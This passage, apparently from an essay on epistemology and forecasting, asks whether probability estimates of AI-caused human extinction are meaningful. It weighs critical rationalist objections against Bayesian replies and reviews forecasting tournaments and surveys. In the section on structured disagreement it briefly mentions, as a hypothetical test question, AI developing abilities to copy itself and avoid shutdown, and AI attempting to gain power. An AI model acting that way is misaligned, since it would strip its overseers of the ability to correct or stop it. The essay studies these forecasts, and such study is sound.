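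Popper also thought that scientists should prefer improbable theories. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, defended this view in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024), a debate in which he and his podcast co-host Ben Chugg argued against the Bayesian Liron Shapira. "Today is Monday and it is raining" has more consequences than "today is Monday", so it can be shown false in more ways and can't be more probable. Bold theories such as Einstein's have many consequences. Masrani said that anyone who only wanted high probability could fill the textbooks with tautologies.

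### Deutsch's refutation

In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, Deutsch argues against the view that science should aim to increase our credence in true theories and that rational credences obey the probability axioms. He told the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that he does not dispute Bayes' theorem itself.

His opening argument is that whatever science tries to maximise is not a probability. Let T be the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Its negation, that fusion does not power the sun, does not explain why the sun shines. So if T has some amount q of what science tries to maximise, not-T has none of it. If q were a probability, not-T would have to have 1 − q.

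A Bayesian can accept this conclusion, because credence measures how strongly someone expects a proposition to be true, not how much it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a received view in which people have degrees of belief in propositions, understood as the conditions under which something is true. A proposition can be true and explain nothing. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure that a lump is not cancer knows something valuable without yet knowing what the lump is.

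Deutsch next considers quantum theory and general relativity, which contradict each other. The probability that both are true is therefore zero, yet a physicist who knows both understands far more than one who knows neither. Bayesians reply that the probability that both are exactly true is indeed zero, but physicists can still be very confident in narrower claims that are consistent with each other, such as that relativity gives the rates of satellite clocks to within some small margin and that quantum theory gives the spectrum of hydrogen. Deutsch would object that these claims include the theories' predictions but leave out their explanations, which he thinks are what the theories consist of.

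The last argument starts from Popper's expectation that better theories will eventually replace all our best theories of fundamental physics. Someone who shares this expectation believes that today's theories are false and their negations true. Yet these false theories contain our deepest knowledge of physics. The Bayesian again answers that a theory's truth is distinct from its explanatory value.

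This answer succeeds, but it abandons the first half of the position Deutsch attacks, that science aims to raise credence in true theories. If credence doesn't measure explanatory value, that can't be science's whole aim, so Bayesians need another account of which hypotheses are worth having and where they come from. Popper's preference for bold theories likewise requires judging a theory's value separately from its probability. Investors who want high returns usually have to accept more risk, but that doesn't mean they want risk or should stop estimating it.

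Deutsch still allows expectations about events. He thinks that quantum theory and relativity are probably both false, yet he expects their predictions to hold in any experiment that anyone currently proposes. He defines such expectations without numbers. A result is expected under a theory if its absence would make the theory problematic. His three arguments are about explanations and don't settle whether someone can have a credence that AI will kill everyone by 2100.

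### Models that are true to a degree

Bayesians who fall back on "approximately true" face an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo (2024) argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that Bayesians assign credences to propositions that are either true or false, whereas much of our best knowledge comes in models that are true to a degree. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, even though it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which mountains show to be false. The spherical model is closer to the truth than a flat one, just as general relativity is closer than Newton's mechanics and Newton's is closer than Aristotle's. Credences in the exact truth of each model would all be near zero and would not preserve this ranking.

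Ngo adds that scientists mostly build models, and that Bayes' theorem does not help them do this. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half of the possibilities. He observes that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum theory and relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. He concludes that Bayesian reasoning suits the special case in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is precisely true. But he also thinks Popper and Deutsch discard too much when they reject induction.

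One commenter replied that an approximation's error can be stated in ordinary units. If Ngo says that a shop is 500 metres away, a Bayesian can be 90 per cent sure that the true distance is between 450 and 550 metres. Similarly, "every point on the Earth's surface is within half a per cent of the average distance from the centre" is simply true, even counting mountains. For vague words, the commenter suggested working out which meaning the speaker has in mind.

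Some vagueness may remain after that, but it needn't rule out probabilities. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) examines how to adapt probabilities when classical logic is in question, as it is for vague propositions. One natural option is to define a person's credence in a claim as the degree of truth they expect it to have. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth, even in principle.

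The commenter's reply works well for distances but less well for a theory like relativity, since no single number measures how far it is from the truth. Human extinction is a comparatively definite outcome, so fuzzy truth is a small problem for forecasting it. The models behind the forecast are a bigger problem. Ngo points out that nobody has a sophisticated model of superintelligence, and that a credence alone doesn't show whether it came from a rigorous model or vague speculation.

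### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published a short proof meant to show that, even if theories have probabilities, evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. Deutsch still relies on this proof, and told Walker that he and a colleague had spent several years trying to make it easier to understand.

Popper and Miller measure support by subtracting the prior from the posterior:

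s(H, E) = P(H|E) − P(H)

The hypothesis H is true exactly when "H or E" and "H or not-E" are both true. At least one of these two claims must be true in any case, so

P(H) = P(H or E) + P(H or not-E) − 1

The same equation holds for the probabilities given E. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the support for H is the sum of the support for its two parts. Since E implies "H or E", learning E raises the probability of that part to 1. Popper and Miller regard "H or not-E" as what remains of H, because it is the weakest claim that implies H when combined with E.

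The probability of "H or not-E" given E is just P(H|E). Its prior probability is 1 − P(E and not-H), which equals 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H|E)). The difference between them is

s(H or not-E, E) = −(1 − P(H|E))(1 − P(E))

Neither bracket can be negative, so this support is never positive. With the engineer's credences about her machine, where H is misalignment and E is a scratched part, the figures are:

| Claim | Before the scratch | After the scratch | Support |
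|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or scratched (H or E) | 0.46 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Misaligned or not scratched (H or not-E) | 0.64 | 0.182 | −0.458 |
| Misaligned (H) | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.082 |

The algebra is correct, but critics dispute whether "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond E. "The machine is misaligned or this part has no scratch" is true whenever the part has no scratch, whether or not the machine is misaligned. Finding a scratch rules out that way for the claim to be true, so its probability falls however strongly the scratch suggests misalignment.

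A prediction about the next part is a more natural example of a claim that goes beyond the evidence. The engineer's credence that the next part will have a scratch rises from 0.44 to about 0.47 (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.4). Popper and Miller could split this prediction into two components as well, and one of them would again lose probability. But an engineer deciding whether to stop the machine needs the credence in the prediction itself, and that credence has risen.

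*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) reviews the published objections. Michael Redhead and Andrew Elby argued that other ways of dividing H are just as reasonable. Isaac Levi argued that evidence should give equal support to claims that are equivalent once the evidence is in. The last two rows of the table break that rule. Both claims end with a probability of 0.182, and their support differs only because their priors differ.

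The 2022 essay also argues more generally that Popper and Miller's conclusion follows from two conditions on support, and not from anything special about induction. The first is that the support for a hypothesis must equal the sum of the support for its two parts. The second is that the part that follows from the evidence must receive at least as much support as the whole hypothesis. Together, these conditions mean that the other part cannot receive positive support, whatever "support" means.

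Their result does show that Bayesians would be wrong to assume that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. The scratch raises the probability of H but lowers the probability of "H or not-E", which H implies. So evidence for a broad theory of how AI systems behave doesn't necessarily make all its predictions more probable.

### Forecasting discoveries

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by rational or scientific methods, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. This argument doesn't depend on whether theories have probabilities.

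Deutsch illustrates this with someone in 1900 trying to forecast future energy production. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left nuclear energy out. A forecaster who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. That forecast would have failed too, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that would stigmatise nuclear energy.

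In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani (2020) applies the argument to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. Masrani accepts conditional forecasts ("if Y happens, X will happen"). He rejects unconditional ones, even when they come with a probability, because a probability would require a distribution over a set of events that we do not know.

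This extension from predictions to probabilities is the weak step, because someone can give odds on an outcome without knowing the content of the discovery behind it. In 1985 nobody knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician could have offered odds that someone would prove it by 2000 (Andrew Wiles did). "Someone proves it" and "nobody proves it" cover every possibility, including methods that no one had thought of. Similarly, Deutsch's forecaster could have reserved some probability for an energy source that nobody yet used.

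The possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of makes long-range credences much less reliable. To update on today's evidence, a Bayesian needs to know how probable that evidence would be in that case, and there is no good way to work that out. Popper's argument therefore gives people a reason to hold these credences loosely and to ignore small differences between them, but it does not make them meaningless.

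Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out forecasts that Masrani and Chugg accept. Chugg is willing to put numbers on asteroid impacts because astronomers have counts, physical models and some idea of our ability to deflect an asteroid. But our ability to deflect one eighty years from now depends on what people learn before then. Deutsch notes that even a prediction of the orbit of Mars holds only if nothing intervenes. Almost every forecast depends on future knowledge to some degree, and forecasts about AI depend on it far more than forecasts about asteroids.

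If future discoveries make extinction unpredictable, they also make survival unpredictable. Shapira asked his guests whether humanity's next hundred years seemed like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani called it solid and said, "I don't think we're going to collapse." He placed AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Even without a probability, this is an unconditional forecast about humanity's future. By his own principles, he can say only that he has yet to hear an argument for doom that survives criticism.

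Masrani has a better objection to how Ord reached his figure. Ord started from experts' overall view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is only 0.00001 per cent. Readers would learn nothing from the exchange, since neither expert has given a reason. This is a fair objection to numbers given without reasons, but it has less force against an estimate like Carlsmith's, whose premises a critic can attack one at a time.

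### Deciding without a number

According to Masrani, a critical rationalist makes decisions by thinking up options, criticising each one as hard as possible, inviting other people to do the same, and choosing the option that best survives the criticism. When a friend was wondering whether to leave his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change something about the work, rather than comparing the expected value of staying with that of quitting. This is a strength of his approach, because a calculation over a fixed list of options can't add a new one.

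It is not clear that Masrani himself avoids judgements of probability. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president puts the military on alert but not the banana plantations, and Alexander took this to imply that the aliens seem more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replied that the president would reject the banana plan because it wouldn't accomplish anything. But the plan would accomplish nothing because the aliens are unlikely to want bananas, so Masrani's criticism of it relies on a comparison of likelihoods, though not a numerical one.

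Masrani's method has also led him to different conclusions about AI at different times. In 2020 he wrote that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised his initial decision to do nothing about unaligned AI, and that spending time and resources on it was the most defensible choice. In the 2024 debate he dismissed fears of superintelligence as science fiction, though he invited Shapira to take him through the full argument. He still worried about autonomous weapons and facial recognition. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but criticism seems to leave as much room for personal judgement as a Bayesian's choice of prior.

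In the debate, Chugg imagined one person putting the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and the political scientist John Mearsheimer putting it at one in fifty. He said they would start to argue about arsenals and incentives, and that a new number at the end would add nothing. Masrani was willing to rate the strength of his beliefs on a ten-point scale, but not to call the ratings probabilities, because he feared people would compare them with risk figures for asteroids and volcanoes, which come from counting past events.

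Shapira tested this with a story about a drunk friend who flips a coin ten times and claims that it will always repeat the same sequence. Masrani wanted to flip the coin again. When Shapira said that they had to bet first, Chugg rejected the friend's claim because he could see no plausible way for a thumb or a coin to do that. Shapira had the same reasons and also gave a 97 per cent chance that the coin was ordinary, but Chugg saw no use for the number.

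A probability becomes useful when someone has to choose a price. Shapira offered to stake $1,000 against Chugg's $10 on either candidate in the coming US presidential election, and Chugg said he would take the bet. For someone who cares only about the money, that is a good deal if the chosen candidate's chance of winning is above about 1 per cent (10/1,010). Chugg agreed that he would eventually refuse if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. If Chugg stopped at $15, he would be acting as if the chance were 40 per cent (10/25). He objected that this figure also reflects a person's attitude to risk, and that it is very different from a statistician's estimate based on data. Both points are correct, but a Bayesian can address them by saying where the number came from.

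A government can't opt out of a decision about AI the way a person can decline a bet on an election, because doing nothing is also a choice, and it can't repeat the century to see what happens. Masrani's correspondent Mauricio, who defended the use of subjective probabilities, pointed out that the second-best explanation may imply serious danger, and that ignoring it would then be reckless. Masrani answered that explanations are discrete, and that averaging quantum theory with relativity doesn't produce a better one.

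Mauricio's point doesn't require averaging explanations. Suppose engineers have two explanations for a crack in a bridge, and only the less convincing one implies the bridge will collapse. They can close the bridge without averaging the two. A critical rationalist could reach the same decision by criticising the plan to leave it open. How long to keep it closed, and at what cost, depends on how seriously the engineers take the less convincing explanation. A ten-point scale may be enough to rank that danger against others, but they can't use it to work out whether the danger justifies spending twice as much or a hundred times as much.

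## Whether AI risk forecasts can be checked against frequencies and track records

Masrani wanted to reserve the word "probability" for figures that come from counting past events. Frequentists build that restriction into their definition of probability, which is the share of trials in which an outcome occurs when people repeat the same kind of trial indefinitely. A coin has a probability of landing heads because anyone can keep tossing it. This century will happen only once, so on the frequentist view human extinction from AI by 2100 has no probability.

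### Frequencies and single cases

*The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (Kyburg, 1993) describes an experiment in which Bayesians and frequentists agree on the arithmetic. Someone picks one of two urns at random and draws a ball. The first urn holds one white ball and one black, and the second holds one white and two black. If the ball is black, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 3/7 that it came from the first urn. A frequentist takes this to mean that over many repetitions, 3/7 of the black balls drawn come from the first urn. But a strict frequentist denies that the draw at eleven o'clock on one particular Friday has a probability of its own.

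Kyburg thought this denial was a mistake, though he also disagreed with Bayesians. A patient or an insurer has to decide about a single case. Applying a frequency to a single case requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which to estimate the frequency. In Kyburg's example, Tom is a miner and a Baptist. The one-year survival rate is 91.7 per cent for miners and 95 per cent for Baptist miners, but Tom's probability of surviving the year can't be both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with available statistics, which here is Baptist miners. For extinction caused by AI, the narrowest class contains no past cases from which to estimate a frequency.

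Kyburg also shows how to reason when the prior is not known exactly. Suppose we know only that each urn has at least a 20 per cent chance of being the one in use. If we apply Bayes' theorem to every prior in that range, the probability of the first urn after drawing a black ball lies between 0.16 and 0.75. A range expresses ignorance better than a single number does, which partly answers Norton's complaint about the probability axioms. But a range wide enough to reflect our uncertainty about AI may not help us choose between policies.

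### Severe tests and models

The philosopher Deborah Mayo applies the frequentist outlook to hypotheses. She argues that a claim earns support only by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The support depends on how reliably the test catches errors, so passing an exam that nearly everyone passes shows little about a student.

Bayesians can express much of Mayo's idea of severe testing with likelihood ratios, because passing a test that false claims usually pass gives a ratio close to 1. The two views differ over a claim that starts with a high prior. A Bayesian may call it probable before anyone has tested it, whereas Mayo would say that it has no support yet. A p(doom) of 10 per cent can accurately report someone's opinion even if no severe test supports it.

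The statistician Andrew Gelman uses Bayesian methods to calculate probabilities within a model, but he does not assign a probability to the model itself. He sees no use in saying that Newton's laws had a 99 per cent probability in 1850, 50 per cent in 1900 and 0.01 per cent by 1920. He prefers to find where a model's predictions fail and expand the model to correct them, partly because comparisons between models can depend heavily on parts of the prior that no data can test.

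A commenter asked whether uncertainty calculated inside a false model must always understate the real uncertainty. Gelman had already acknowledged that if he doesn't fully accept any of his models, he can't fully accept the conclusions he draws within them, and that he had no great answer to this. The problem is acute for AI because most of the disagreement is about which model to use. Another commenter sensibly suggested limiting Gelman's rule to models that everyone knows to be false, since people can still estimate the probability of a claim that may be true, such as human extinction by 2100.

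### Asteroids and the missing reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) they object to governments basing policy on the ones given for AI existential risk. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases or by deducing it from a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can do neither for human extinction caused by AI, so the estimates are guesses.

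Astronomers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though they have never seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency depends on energy, then extend the relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They can combine this with an estimate, based on physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, of how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide.

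For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. We can't tell from existing theories either. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control it.

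Narayanan and Kapoor accept that whether past cases can support a forecast is a matter of degree. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers they use. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015, also belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction is much further from anything in the record. Their argument is convincing against anyone who treats the difference between 3 and 5 per cent as meaningful, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is small.

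### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates small risks

A forecaster who can't justify a number might still have a good track record. Researchers measure track records with scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

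Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such rule can expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor of ε = 0.01. Their forecasts follow different rules on only 1 per cent of questions, and on those F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is roughly ε. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is therefore about ε². Meanwhile, luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1. After N questions, F's advantage stands out only if

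√(0.1/N) is much smaller than ε², so N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

Under the Brier score the advantage shrinks to about ε³, and the number of questions grows to about a trillion.

These figures depend on F and G answering *different* sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck would cancel out wherever their forecasts agreed. F's average advantage would be about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores would also be about ε²/4. F would have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after about 11/ε² questions, or roughly 100,000. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1 per cent, and a tournament could concentrate on such questions. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If G gave 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability was one in a million, G's forecasts would imply a 95 per cent chance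 of at least one happening, but almost certainly none would.

Researchers can detect inflated forecasts of rare events when they have enough comparable events to score, but they don't have enough for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with an expert election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe the announcement, whether measuring the forecaster's skill would take a thousand questions or a hundred million.

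They also suspect that the logarithmic rule pushes estimates up, because its penalty is infinite for anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should choose the higher end, but explain more precisely in a note that the forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks 2 per cent and one in a million equally plausible should report about 1 per cent. To a Bayesian, this is the person's credence, though readers may mistake it for the value the person finds most plausible.

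### Making policy without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that governments should also check how their policies would perform if the risk were high.

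As with Chugg's bets, a decision can depend on a probability that nobody has named. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On those figures alone, the restriction is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 per cent. A government that accepts the figures but rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this principle to restrictions on the open release of AI models. Such restrictions would harm identifiable people and companies. This is a serious political argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But the people whom a catastrophe would kill also have a claim to protection, and whether the state may leave them exposed to that risk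 depends on how large it is.

Forecasters add that giving a number commits people in a way that using a word such as "negligible" doesn't. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in a million and says a national blackout caused by AI would raise it to one in a thousand. By Carlsmith's bound, that person can give the blackout at most a 0.1 per cent chance. If the blackout happens, everyone can see that the person considered it very unlikely.

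Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A p(doom) likewise leaves out how the catastrophe would happen, which anyone trying to prevent it most needs to know.

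### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, mainly about politics and economics. They made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and wrote explanations, with prizes for good ones. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

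| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation about how AI might behave, unsupported by quantitative models.

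Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The best scorers gave lower risks of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts, though these groups had only 16 and 5 members. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with one another's views as well as insight.

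Despite their low medians, superforecasters joined experts in giving AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. The two groups still disagreed about the risk itself. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

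### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The first three results in the table are scores on standard tests of language models, and the last is AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

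| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. But experts also expected faster progress in green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions in their fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters.

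Both groups did far better than members of the public, so the tournament measured some skill. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, since choosing the most accurate participants would not help anyone decide whether to believe a high or a low p(doom). The result doesn't rule out a connection, because the test used only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects. The next group of questions will not have answers until 2030.

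Superforecasters may put the risk low partly because they underestimate the speed of AI progress, but this can't explain most of the gap between them and AI experts. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of six about what would happen after it arrived.

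Waiting to see whether humanity survives will not settle that disagreement soon. The median forecast probability that AI will not cause human extinction by 2030 is 99.98 per cent for the experts and 99.9999 per cent for the superforecasters. The likelihood ratio is about 1.0002, so survival until then would provide almost no evidence about which group is right.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

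In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

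The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that these changes had not come from arguments made during the project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, about 34 per cent reported some change in their beliefs.

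The gap exists partly because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. They found the worried participants through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much experts in general disagree.

The organisers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side could summarise the other's case well. But one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

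The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, and its absence would reassure the other side. By conservation of expected evidence, neither side could expect its own credence to change on average, but each could expect the other's to change because they gave the finding different probabilities. Still, the participants' answers implied that answering this question would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

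Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The worried group would respond most to progress in aligning AI, and the sceptics to new lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Economic growth from AI, though often debated, would do little to change either group's views.

The two groups' forecasts for longer periods were close. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a median 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

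The disagreement reflected two different reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are facts about the past, but neither side had a frequency that could show which of them AI resembles.

Another commenter on the forum thought the sceptics' refusal to raise their estimates was strong evidence against the case for catastrophe, because they had good forecasting records and little to lose by going up to 2 or 3 per cent. That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that the tournament's results show no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, and superforecasters have proved especially poor at predicting AI progress.

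### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 per cent of people. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10 per cent. Without either assumption it is 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

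AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In September, the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6 per cent, while human experts had forecast 2 per cent. Individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

In July an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, but it is doubtful that this skill extends to questions about AI itself. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and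 it solved one within months.

Alexander also describes a way to give forecasters the repeated trials that frequentists ask for. Researchers at the Institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can replay a saved game many times to count how often each outcome occurs, and change one decision to see its effect. This can show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game, though the real world may work differently.

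Smaller disasters offer a more direct check. Harford points out that people can't test a forecast of extinction by setting a deadline and waiting, but they can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had about a one in four chance of happening by 2031.

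Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics governs both. Extrapolating from smaller AI disasters to extinction is harder, because the forecasters expected the smaller ones to come most often from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which need not involve a system that escapes human control. Superforecasters also thought such a disaster slightly more likely than experts did, so if one occurred, it would be poor evidence for the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk.
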